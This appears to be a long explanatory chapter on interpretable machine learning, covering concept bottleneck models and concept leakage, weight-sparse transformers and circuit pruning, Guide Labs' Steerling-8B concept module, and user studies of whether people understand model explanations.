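ProtoPNet's prototypes are pieces of pictures, and people have to work out what each piece has in common with the new picture. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of judging the severity of arthritis from an X-ray. One network, *g*, takes the X-ray, *x*, and estimates concepts such as whether the knee has bone spurs. A second model, *f*, predicts the severity from those estimates alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

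Training can use two measures of error, one for the final prediction and one for the concepts. If *y* is the true severity and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the true value of concept *j*, joint training minimises the sum over all training pictures of

*L*<sub>task</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *L*<sub>concept</sub>(*g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*), *c*<sub>*j*</sub>).

The number λ sets how much getting the concepts right matters in training. If it is 0, nothing in training makes the units correspond to their names. If it is very large, the network learns the concepts accurately but may predict the severity less accurately.

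Builders can also train the two parts separately. In *sequential* training, they train *g* first and then train *f* on its estimates, so *f* can learn to allow for *g*'s common mistakes. In *independent* training, they train *f* on the true concepts, and it receives *g*'s estimates only when the model is in use.

A doctor can correct a concept's value and see the prediction change, which isn't possible in an ordinary network because it has no concept values to correct. Suppose *f* calculates severity as 0.5, plus 1.2 times the bone spur value, plus 0.8 times the narrow joint space value. For one X-ray, *g* gives bone spurs a value of 0.2 and a narrow joint space a value of 0.9, so the predicted severity is 1.46. The doctor can clearly see a bone spur and changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the prediction to 2.42.

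In the 2020 experiments, all three ways of training bottleneck models gave task errors comparable to those of ordinary networks. But the bottleneck models had learned from concept labels, which the ordinary networks did not have. When the researchers trained ordinary networks to predict the concepts as well as the final answer, without forcing the answer to depend on the concepts, the errors were lower. For someone who already has concept labels, this stronger network is the relevant comparison, and the bottleneck loses more accuracy against it.

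Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the concepts leave out something relevant. *f* cannot distinguish two bird species that match on every listed concept, even if an expert could tell them apart by their songs or the shapes of their tails. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) points out that reducing an image to a small set of concepts may discard information in this way, and doubts that the learned concepts always mean what their names suggest. Adding concepts can recover some of the lost information, but it gives people more to label and read.

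### The cost of labels, experts and computing

Concept labels can cost more than training the model. Checking 10,000 pictures for 100 concepts takes a million judgements, which is about 556 hours of work at two seconds each. Students could probably label pictures of birds, but only a specialist can judge many of the features in an X-ray. Experts also have to choose the concepts, and may discover only after training that they left out an important one.

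Newer designs avoid most of this labelling. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) explains that models trained on pictures and text together, especially CLIP, have removed the need for people to label concepts in each picture. CLIP can score how well a photograph matches a phrase such as "red beak", and the builder can use that score as the concept's value. Concept models built this way take much less work, but any mistake CLIP makes in scoring a concept becomes part of the model. People still need to check a sample to find out how often this happens.

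Some of these designs also arrange concepts in a hierarchy, such as "beak colour" under "head", and experts may have to specify it by hand. CHOQOLATE learns the hierarchy during training instead.

For tables, the main drawback is the extra time needed to fit the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the smallest or sparsest model took much longer to train. For numerical predictions, EBMs and methods that search for a short formula usually did best. For yes-or-no questions, no method was reliably ahead, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which method would do best. A builder who needs a readable classifier may therefore have to try several.

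EBMs take a moderate amount of time to fit. In Erickson and colleagues' 2025 tests, trying about 200 settings took a median of 22 minutes per 1,000 rows for the EBM, 7 minutes for LightGBM and 109 minutes for RealMLP. The best EBM entry predicted about 13 times as fast as LightGBM's and 50 times as fast as RealMLP's. A hospital that fits a model once and uses it for years would save far more time in prediction than it lost in fitting.

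## Language models built to be interpretable, and what they cost

Nobody has found a way to write good text by adding up one curve per word, so the interpretable models that work for tables are little help with language. People who want an interpretable language model usually keep the transformer and change how they train it, so that they can understand part of its computation. Two recent projects report very different overheads. Researchers at OpenAI built small transformers that take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, in which the parts added for interpretability contain only about 4% of the model's 8 billion weights.

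### Transformers with almost no connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections. Many researchers suspect that such a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron only a few connections.

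Researchers trained transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Even a sparse model is too big to read all at once, so the researchers wrote 20 small tasks. In each task, the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. A pruning program then looks for the smallest part of the network that can do the task:

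1. Give every neuron and internal channel (a *node*) a switch. When the switch is off, the node stays fixed at its average value on ordinary code.
2. Adjust the switches to reduce the model's error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on.
3. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target error, usually equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them (the *edges*) form a circuit. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal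 from there. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model uses to close the text.

The attention step is simple enough to check by hand. The head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in proportion to *e* raised to the power of a score. Suppose the opening mark scores 6 and 20 other tokens each score 0. The mark then gets

*e*<sup>6</sup> / (*e*<sup>6</sup> + 20) ≈ 95%

of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is +1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head passes on about +0.95 or −0.95.

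On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off a circuit and left the rest of the network on, the model did much worse at the task, so it seems to rely on those nodes. But they worked out only three circuits in detail. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

One of the three circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect a list within a list. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should therefore raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice, while a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it only once. Both kinds of input caused the predicted mistakes in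 the complete model, and the long lists also caused them in ordinary transformers of similar ability. An investigator could have found these mistakes with queries alone, but reading the circuit showed which queries to try.

### Why removing weights takes more computation

A model with so few connections is still expensive to run, mainly because AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 989 trillion operations of this kind a second but only about 60 trillion of other kinds. A program can use the fast part of the chip and spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero, or it can pick out the scattered non-zero weights and use the slow part.

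Training these models also wastes computation, because the program must calculate an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero, to decide which to keep. Better software could reduce the waste, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not make such models as efficient as ordinary ones. They don't expect these models ever to match the most capable systems, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

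### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit is useful only if the complete model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But pruning could also find a small circuit for a task the model never performs. Drori made up a task in which the next word should be "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

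A reader of Drori's post suggests how this can happen. Many nodes in a network have effects that normally cancel out, so a search that switches off the right ones can leave a combination that produces almost any answer.

Another of Drori's tests used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every sentence used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The complete model must have used the first method, because it still gave the right word an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits used the second method and were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender.

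These results count against the pruning method but not against training sparse models. Drori also set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. The bracket circuit predicted how the complete model would behave on new kinds of input, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed. Passing this test is much better evidence of faithfulness than a circuit's size or its score on the task used to find it.

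### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied weights individually instead of pruning the model for a task. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large amount of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess about when the weight matters. One program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

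To test a program, they removed the weight everywhere except in the parts of the text that the program picked out. They counted the weight as interpretable only if this restored at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and if keeping the weight only in the rest of the text restored at most 25%. A program also failed if it picked out more than half of the text. The best program for each weight then had to do reliably well on ten new samples of text.

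By this standard, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable. In a sparse model that Drori trained, the figure was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models met the standard.

Sparse training therefore seems to make single weights much easier to describe, though most still have no reliable description. Some of those weights may have simple roles that the programs couldn't express because they looked only at nearby words. The descriptions are also incomplete, since they show where a weight matters, such as at the word "import", but not what the model uses it to work out.

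### The concept module in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs left most of the transformer unchanged and added a readable step at the end, called a *concept module*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this module, a looser version of a concept bottleneck.

To predict a word, a transformer first produces a list of numbers, *h*. Its output layer then uses *h* to calculate a score for every possible word. The concept module sits between these two steps and splits *h* into three parts:

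*h* = Σ *k*<sub>*i*</sub>*K*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ *u*<sub>*j*</sub>*U*<sub>*j*</sub> + ε.

The first sum covers *known concepts*, which have names such as "football". Each has its own list of numbers, *K*<sub>*i*</sub>, and a strength, *k*<sub>*i*</sub>, between 0 and 1. The second sum covers *unknown concepts*, which the model learned without being given their names. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

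The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each word's score splits into the same parts. Suppose the score for "goalkeeper" is 7, of which the concept "football" contributes 4, other known concepts 1, unknown concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.5. If an engineer removes only the football term, the score falls by exactly 4.

The parts would add up to the right score even if the concepts were random lists of numbers, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. The split is informative only if the concepts mean what their names suggest and the residual is small. Training therefore rewards the model for giving known concepts the right strengths and for using unknown concepts to fill in what the known ones miss. It also discourages the two kinds of concept from carrying the same information, and randomly drops the residual so that the model can't depend on it.

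After the main training and a shorter second stage, known and unknown concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the scores on average. This figure doesn't show how much of a prediction people can read, because it includes unknown concepts, which outnumber known ones three to one. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If known concepts added 10 to a score, unknown concepts subtracted 9 and the residual added 1, the concepts would be credited with 95%, even though the residual supplied half of the final score of 2.

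Madsen and colleagues also removed the residual completely from a test model with about 1 billion weights, so that every part of a score would come from some concept. The test model was so much less capable that they kept the residual in Steerling.

### Labelling a trillion words of text

A concept module needs labelled training text. Guide Labs had a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, which gave about 14 million different tags. Software then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and a language model named the groups. The final library has 33,732 concepts, nearly all about the content of a text. About 80 describe its tone, and only eight concern behaviour relevant to AI alignment.

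A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. At ten seconds a passage, this would have taken one person about 3,500 years. By a common rule of thumb, the labelling took only about 2% as much computation as training Steerling. Automatic labelling therefore removes one of the largest burdens of building a concept bottleneck, but the labelling model's mistakes become part of the training data.

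Guide Labs tested whether the names make sense to people. For each of 100 sampled concepts, people saw only its most typical words. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and little or none in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing who had written each name. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. So the names are usually good when there is a clear idea to name, but some concepts in the library may not represent a clear idea.

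### Blanks that the model has seen before

Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it was trained on inputs where any position could be blank. An investigator can therefore test whether a word in a prompt mattered by replacing it with a blank, without giving the model an unnatural input.

Madsen and colleagues lose part of this advantage by using integrated gradients, which gradually change the numbers for a word from those for a blank to those for the actual word. They describe the inputs along this path as similar to those the model was trained on, but it was trained on words and blanks, not on mixtures of the two. Replacing the word with a blank and running the model again would avoid the problem. This is a black-box query, so a design meant to make a model interpretable can also make black-box queries more trustworthy.

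### What Guide Labs guarantees

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* if its explanations meet five conditions:

- The model uses the parts named in the explanation to calculate its output.
- The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those parts.
- The changes are of a kind the model met in training.
- The names are accurate descriptions for people.
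- The explanation accounts for at least a stated share of the output and reports the rest.

They apply this definition to particular questions and don't claim that people can understand the whole network. A user can learn that the football concept raised the score for "goalkeeper". But the transformer computes football's relevance before the concept module runs, and that part of the calculation is as hard to interpret as in any other language model. The explanation also covers only one output at a time. If Steerling had a secret trigger, users might find a clue in its concepts after someone had used the trigger, but they couldn't use the concepts to identify it beforehand.

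A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that carries information about gender as well. The concept's contribution to each score would be correct, but a reader would not know from the name that it included gender.

The third condition, about changes made to the model during training, mattered in practice. Guide Labs wanted users to steer Steerling by adding a concept's list of numbers inside the transformer. After the main training, about a third of the concepts they tested did not respond to this at any strength they tried. They attributed this to the model never having been steered during training, so they added some steering to the second stage. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the text expresses a concept with how well it reads, the score for steering then rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Naming the concept in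 the prompt had scored 1.16 before the second stage.

### Whether the cost stays small as models grow

The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up a smaller share of the weights in larger models. Doubling the length of *h* roughly doubles the size of the module but quadruples the size of each transformer layer. The module contains about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model and about 4% in Steerling, and it would contain less than 1% in the largest models.

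Besides adding weights, having to represent concepts might make a model learn less well. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models with and without the module, using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 1,000. Some were diffusion models and others generated text from left to right. They fitted curves to the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and concluded that the module makes predictions slightly worse, but that this effect doesn't grow with scale.

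The curves don't establish this very well. For left-to-right models, ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues explain that the improvement looks steeper with the module because the library is far too big for the smallest models and makes them unusually bad. This is more plausible than the concepts making models improve faster. But if the library distorts the small models' results this much, those results are a poor basis for estimating how much it worsens large models.

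The researchers also estimated the loss that each kind of model would approach with unlimited weights and training text. This limit should depend mostly on how unpredictable the text is, so adding concepts should hardly change it.

| Kind of model | Estimated limit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
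| Diffusion with concepts | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

The estimated limits fell a lot when the models had concepts, and the intervals are so wide that they include both no lasting disadvantage and a substantial one.

A fit to the small models predicted that Steerling would have a loss of 2.61, and its actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly close for such a large jump in scale, though it means Steerling gave the right words roughly 10% less probability than predicted. The result also doesn't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because Guide Labs compared Steerling with other groups' models, not with an identical model that lacked the module. Comparing diffusion models only with one another also leaves out any performance lost by choosing diffusion, which Guide Labs did partly for interpretability.

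Madsen and colleagues report that their measures of interpretability also improved with scale. For instance, larger models recognised concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. The researchers are less sure how fast each measure improves. For the overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, one fit predicted 2.16 for Steerling and another predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, better than the first prediction but worse than the second.

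### How Steerling compares with other models

Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. That was about 11% lower, in relative terms, than the 57.8% average of six other models of similar size, though Steerling beat two of them, LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Its result looks respectable given that all six used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training.

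Steerling was further behind after being trained to follow instructions. It averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 45.4% for five similar models, a relative gap of about 26%. The models it was compared with are also fairly old. The newest came out in early 2025.

The concept module might account for most of either gap or almost none of it, because other factors also held Steerling back. It had less computation, and its main training text contained little mathematics or code. Guide Labs also made the mistake of blanking out more and more of the text as training went on. Eventually the model often had too little left to learn from, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak. Changing the blanking schedule and the training text in the second stage raised that score by 17 percentage points.

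### Paying for the parts people can read

The two projects report different measures. OpenAI gives the extra computation needed to match an ordinary model, while Guide Labs gives added weights and test scores without a matching control. Still, the difference is large, and the most likely explanation is that OpenAI tried to make far more of the calculation readable. OpenAI's method restricts nearly every connection in the network, whereas Guide Labs added a module at the end without restricting how the transformer computes the concepts.

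Each project also has its own evidence for this explanation. When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues removed more of a model's connections while keeping its total size fixed, its circuits became smaller but it predicted code less well. Guide Labs found that a smaller test model lost too much ability without the residual, the part of each score that no concept explained.

Other designs also make only part of the calculation readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe several in their survey of interpretable language models.

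| Design | What people can read | What remains hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack models | A set of meanings for each word, which the model adds up to make a prediction | How the model decides how much each meaning counts |
| Codebook features | Which entries from a learned list stand in for the model's internal values | How the model gets from one set of entries to the next |
| CB-LLM | The contribution of named concepts | A second pathway without named concepts |
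| B-cos models | How much each part of one input contributed | Why the contributions change from one input to another |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Which small networks handled each word | What happens inside those networks |

Named concepts never capture everything a model needs, so CB-LLM adds a second pathway to preserve the model's ability, as Steerling does with its unknown concepts and residual. CB-LLM's training tries to remove information about the named concepts from this pathway so that the model can't use it to bypass them. Codebook features don't need labelled text, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models. B-cos models can start from an existing language model, which avoids training one from scratch.

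If readable computation is expensive, builders can save money by making only the most important parts readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried a version of this on an existing ordinary transformer. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with translators that converted each model's internal values into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quoted text with the wrong mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

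They suggest training such a sparse partner only on an important subject, such as deception, instead of on everything a large model can do. This should take much less computation. But the sparse partner is a second model that imitates the first, so investigators would still have to check that the large model works the same way.

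## Whether people understand the result

Shapley values, rule lists and Steerling's concepts can all be accurate but of little use if people misread them. Researchers can test whether people understand these explanations by asking them to predict what a model will do or to notice when it is wrong.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a linear model. One version used only floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight features. Some people could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat, so any difference between the groups should come from how the researchers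 presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new flats, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were much better at guessing its predictions. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version. On ordinary flats, most people would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

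The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, the same as for 350 square feet of floor space, so its prediction was almost certainly far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The difference was fairly small, about 0.2 standard deviations. It was about 0.3 in a second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

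Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, people who saw the weights again did worse, but the difference largely disappeared when a message warned people that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Both results fit this explanation, and a warning is easy to add to a real system.

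The researchers had designed the three-bathroom flat after reading the model's weights and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Doctors also found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model by studying its curves, not while deciding about a patient. A readable model may therefore help most when experts inspect it before anyone uses it, and showing its weights beside every decision may add little or even do harm.

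### Teachers, property workers and decision trees

Rudin's case for readable models assumes that people find them easier to understand than black boxes. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 168 people who work in schools and 168 who work in property. The school workers saw models that predict which students will fail, and the property workers saw models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear model) and one black box (with or without a chart of Shapley values).

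Bell and colleagues asked people to predict each model's output for one student or house, and then to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. They found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task, and people rated the readable models as more confusing. School staff made their best predictions for the black box shown without Shapley values, and property workers for the black box shown with them.

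Decision trees did worst on the second task. Many people chose the feature at the top of the tree or at one of its endpoints, although the instructions included information about which features mattered most. The feature tested first isn't always the most important, since a feature tested several times lower down may affect more predictions.

These results are limited evidence against readable models. Everyone saw the feature importance information, so even the plain black box came with an explanation, which contained the answer to the second question. Some people also misread this question and named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house. Each comparison had only about 160 answers on each side, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of 10 percentage points. People also spent about ten minutes on the whole survey, much less than an expert would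 need to check a model.

Anyone can determine a small decision tree's output by following its branches, but people given a tree were no better at predicting the output than people given a black box. A model can be simulatable in Lipton's sense even if its users don't simulate it.

### Judging explanations of pictures

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared one post-hoc method with three readable designs for images, in 19 small online studies with 950 participants in total. The post-hoc method, GradCAM, produces a heatmap of the regions that influenced a network's output. Among the readable designs, BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with learned prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

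Most of the studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Method | Accepted the prediction when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong | Found the right species among four, when the model was right |
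|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. BagNet and ProtoPNet helped people tell right from wrong predictions somewhat better than GradCAM did. The gap between the first two columns was 18 to 20 percentage points for those two methods and 5 for GradCAM. But GradCAM helped most with choosing among four species when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM found the true species only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

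BagNet always predicts the species with the strongest heatmap. But when people tried to pick BagNet's prediction from four heatmaps, they were right only about half the time, even on pictures that BagNet classified correctly. The heatmaps look too similar for people to apply even this simple rule by eye.

The prototype models had a different problem, which seems to lie in how they compare image patches. Most people could follow a simple decision tree, but people's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no relationship to ProtoTree's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06).

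*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE had people rate vague qualities on too fine a scale and presented the prototypes differently from how the models use them, for instance by hiding the similarity scores. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions were overwhelming. ProtoPNet shows ten prototypes for each prediction, and ProtoTree has 511 decision points. So HIVE may underestimate what a bird expert could learn from the complete explanations, but most people would probably find those even harder to use.

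People still liked having explanations, even though the explanations rarely helped them catch a mistake. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Example pictures for a network's units

People did much better on a narrower question. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) asked them to predict how individual units in an image network respond. One common way to show what a unit detects is to generate an artificial picture that activates it as strongly as possible. A simpler way is to run the network on many photographs and show the ones that activate the unit most.

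In the main experiment, ten people saw either artificial pictures or photographs for a unit in the network, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with artificial pictures and 92% with photographs (guessing would give 50%). Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and people familiar with such networks did no better than beginners. With one example picture instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% for artificial pictures and 73% for photographs.

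The samples were small, and the researchers made the task as easy as they could. One of the two new photographs always activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, so the high scores don't show that people could predict ordinary responses. The study is good evidence that examples help people predict a unit's responses better than artificial pictures do. Choosing the examples requires access to the unit's activations but not to gradients, which are normally used to make the artificial pictures.

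### Concepts that carry other information

The concept names in a concept bottleneck model can be misleading even if its arithmetic is exact, because a unit can also carry information unrelated to its name. This problem is called *concept leakage*.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in pictures of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained a second network to judge from those two values whether the digit was odd or even. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the right value for both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have been right only half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

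The second network could do this because the first gives probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A 7 might get a 2% probability of being a four, and a 0 might get 0.1%. Both mean "no", but the difference depends on the digit's shape, and the second network can learn to use it. The first network's training didn't reward it for passing on this information, since Mahinpei and colleagues trained it before the second network existed.

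Training both parts together can make the leakage worse. In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of the facts. Someone who knows just those two facts can be sure of the answer when both are true or both are false, and has to guess otherwise, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because the units named for those two facts also carried information about the third.

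A reader of such a model would draw false conclusions, such as that two facts were enough to determine the answer, or that one fact mattered more than it did. Leakage also makes it riskier for a doctor to correct a concept. In the arthritis model, if the value 0.2 for "bone spurs" also carries information about the width of the joint, changing it to 1 erases that information, and the predicted severity may change for the wrong reason.

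### How well the remedies for leakage work

Mahinpei and colleagues tested three remedies, and none fully prevented leakage. The first was training the concepts first, which gave the 69% on the digits. The second was adding a spare unit for missing concepts, but the unit often failed to learn the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the named ones. The third was removing correlations between the concepts' representations, but uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. When Mahinpei and colleagues tested this remedy, they could still predict each concept from units meant for the others.

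Another remedy is to round each probability to "yes" or "no" before the second part of the model receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to unrounded probabilities. Rounding would solve the problem in the digit example, since both values would become "no". But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a lot about a picture. Ten such answers can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of picture.

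Comparing the two versions is useful even if a builder doesn't want to round. If the model is much more accurate with probabilities than with rounded answers, it is probably using information that its concept names don't cover. The builder can then ask experts to suggest better concepts.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts. It describes later remedies, including a side channel that lets the model use the image directly as well as the concepts. The extra information can then pass through the side channel, so the concepts may keep their proper meanings, but people can no longer read the whole basis for a prediction. The second pathway in CB-LLM has the same drawback.

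### Prototypes that match on features people can't see

ProtoPNet explains its classifications by matching parts of a picture to similar parts of training pictures. These explanations help only if the network's similarity ratings agree with a person's judgment. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the network can rate parts as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look alike.

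First, they altered each colour value in photographs of birds by at most about 3% of its range, a change people could hardly see. The network still named the right species, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. When they tried to move any of a picture's five best-matching prototypes to the wrong place, they succeeded for 99.5% of pictures with one ProtoPNet and 93% with another.

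The changes were deliberate, so this matters mainly if someone wants to mislead readers of the explanations. The second experiment used a fault that could easily happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training pictures of half the species, as if they had come from a different source. One resulting network was right about 80% of the time on test pictures compressed the same way, but only 45% of the time on the uncompressed originals. It had learned to use traces of compression that people barely notice. Its explanations still showed matching heads and wings, so a reader would not have learned that compression mattered.

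Each problem has a partial remedy, but the costs are very different:

| Problem | Remedy | Effect | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny deliberate changes | Train on pictures altered to fool the network | Success rate falls from 93–99.5% to 27–34% | Falls from 76–80% to 56–59% |
| Compression | Compress random training pictures of every species | Similarity scores become steadier, but not completely stable | 76–78%, close to normal |

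The second remedy takes little work, but a builder has to suspect compression before using it. Hospitals' scanners could leave other traces that nobody has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where people may not notice that a match makes no sense. They found the compression fault with a black-box test, running the network on two versions of a picture and comparing the results. Readable designs need such tests too, because the prototypes alone would not have revealed the fault.

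### What people made of Steerling's concept names

In Guide Labs' study of the concept names in Steerling's library, people judged each concept from a list of its most typical words. Software ranked the words in passages labelled with the concept by

lift = (word's frequency in those passages) / (word's frequency in all passages).

If "goalkeeper" makes up one word in 1,000 in passages labelled "football" and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine people used these lists to name concepts and rated how clearly the words suggested a single idea. Their ratings averaged 3.52 out of 5, with moderate agreement between them.

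Eight people then compared the library's names with the human ones. The choices also included false names borrowed from related concepts, to check that people weren't just approving any plausible name.

| Source of the name | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Steerling's library | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

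The library's names beat human ones by a wider margin when the word lists were clear than when they were confusing, which suggests the language model was describing real patterns. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't check every concept, and that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked.

A more important limit is that the word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling's own activations. The study shows that "football" is a good name for a group of passages, but not that Steerling's "football" unit responds only to football. To test the model's own concepts, Guide Labs had another language model rate how well each name matched the words the concept promotes most. This check would catch a concept that represents something entirely different from its name, but it could easily miss one that also carries a little information about something else.

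Steerling has some of the features that allowed leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments. Its concepts can have any strength between 0 and 1, and it learned them while learning to predict text. Its training discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts, but not among known concepts. The study also didn't test whether people who see Steerling's concepts can predict its answers or catch its mistakes, the two tasks that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people using a much simpler model.
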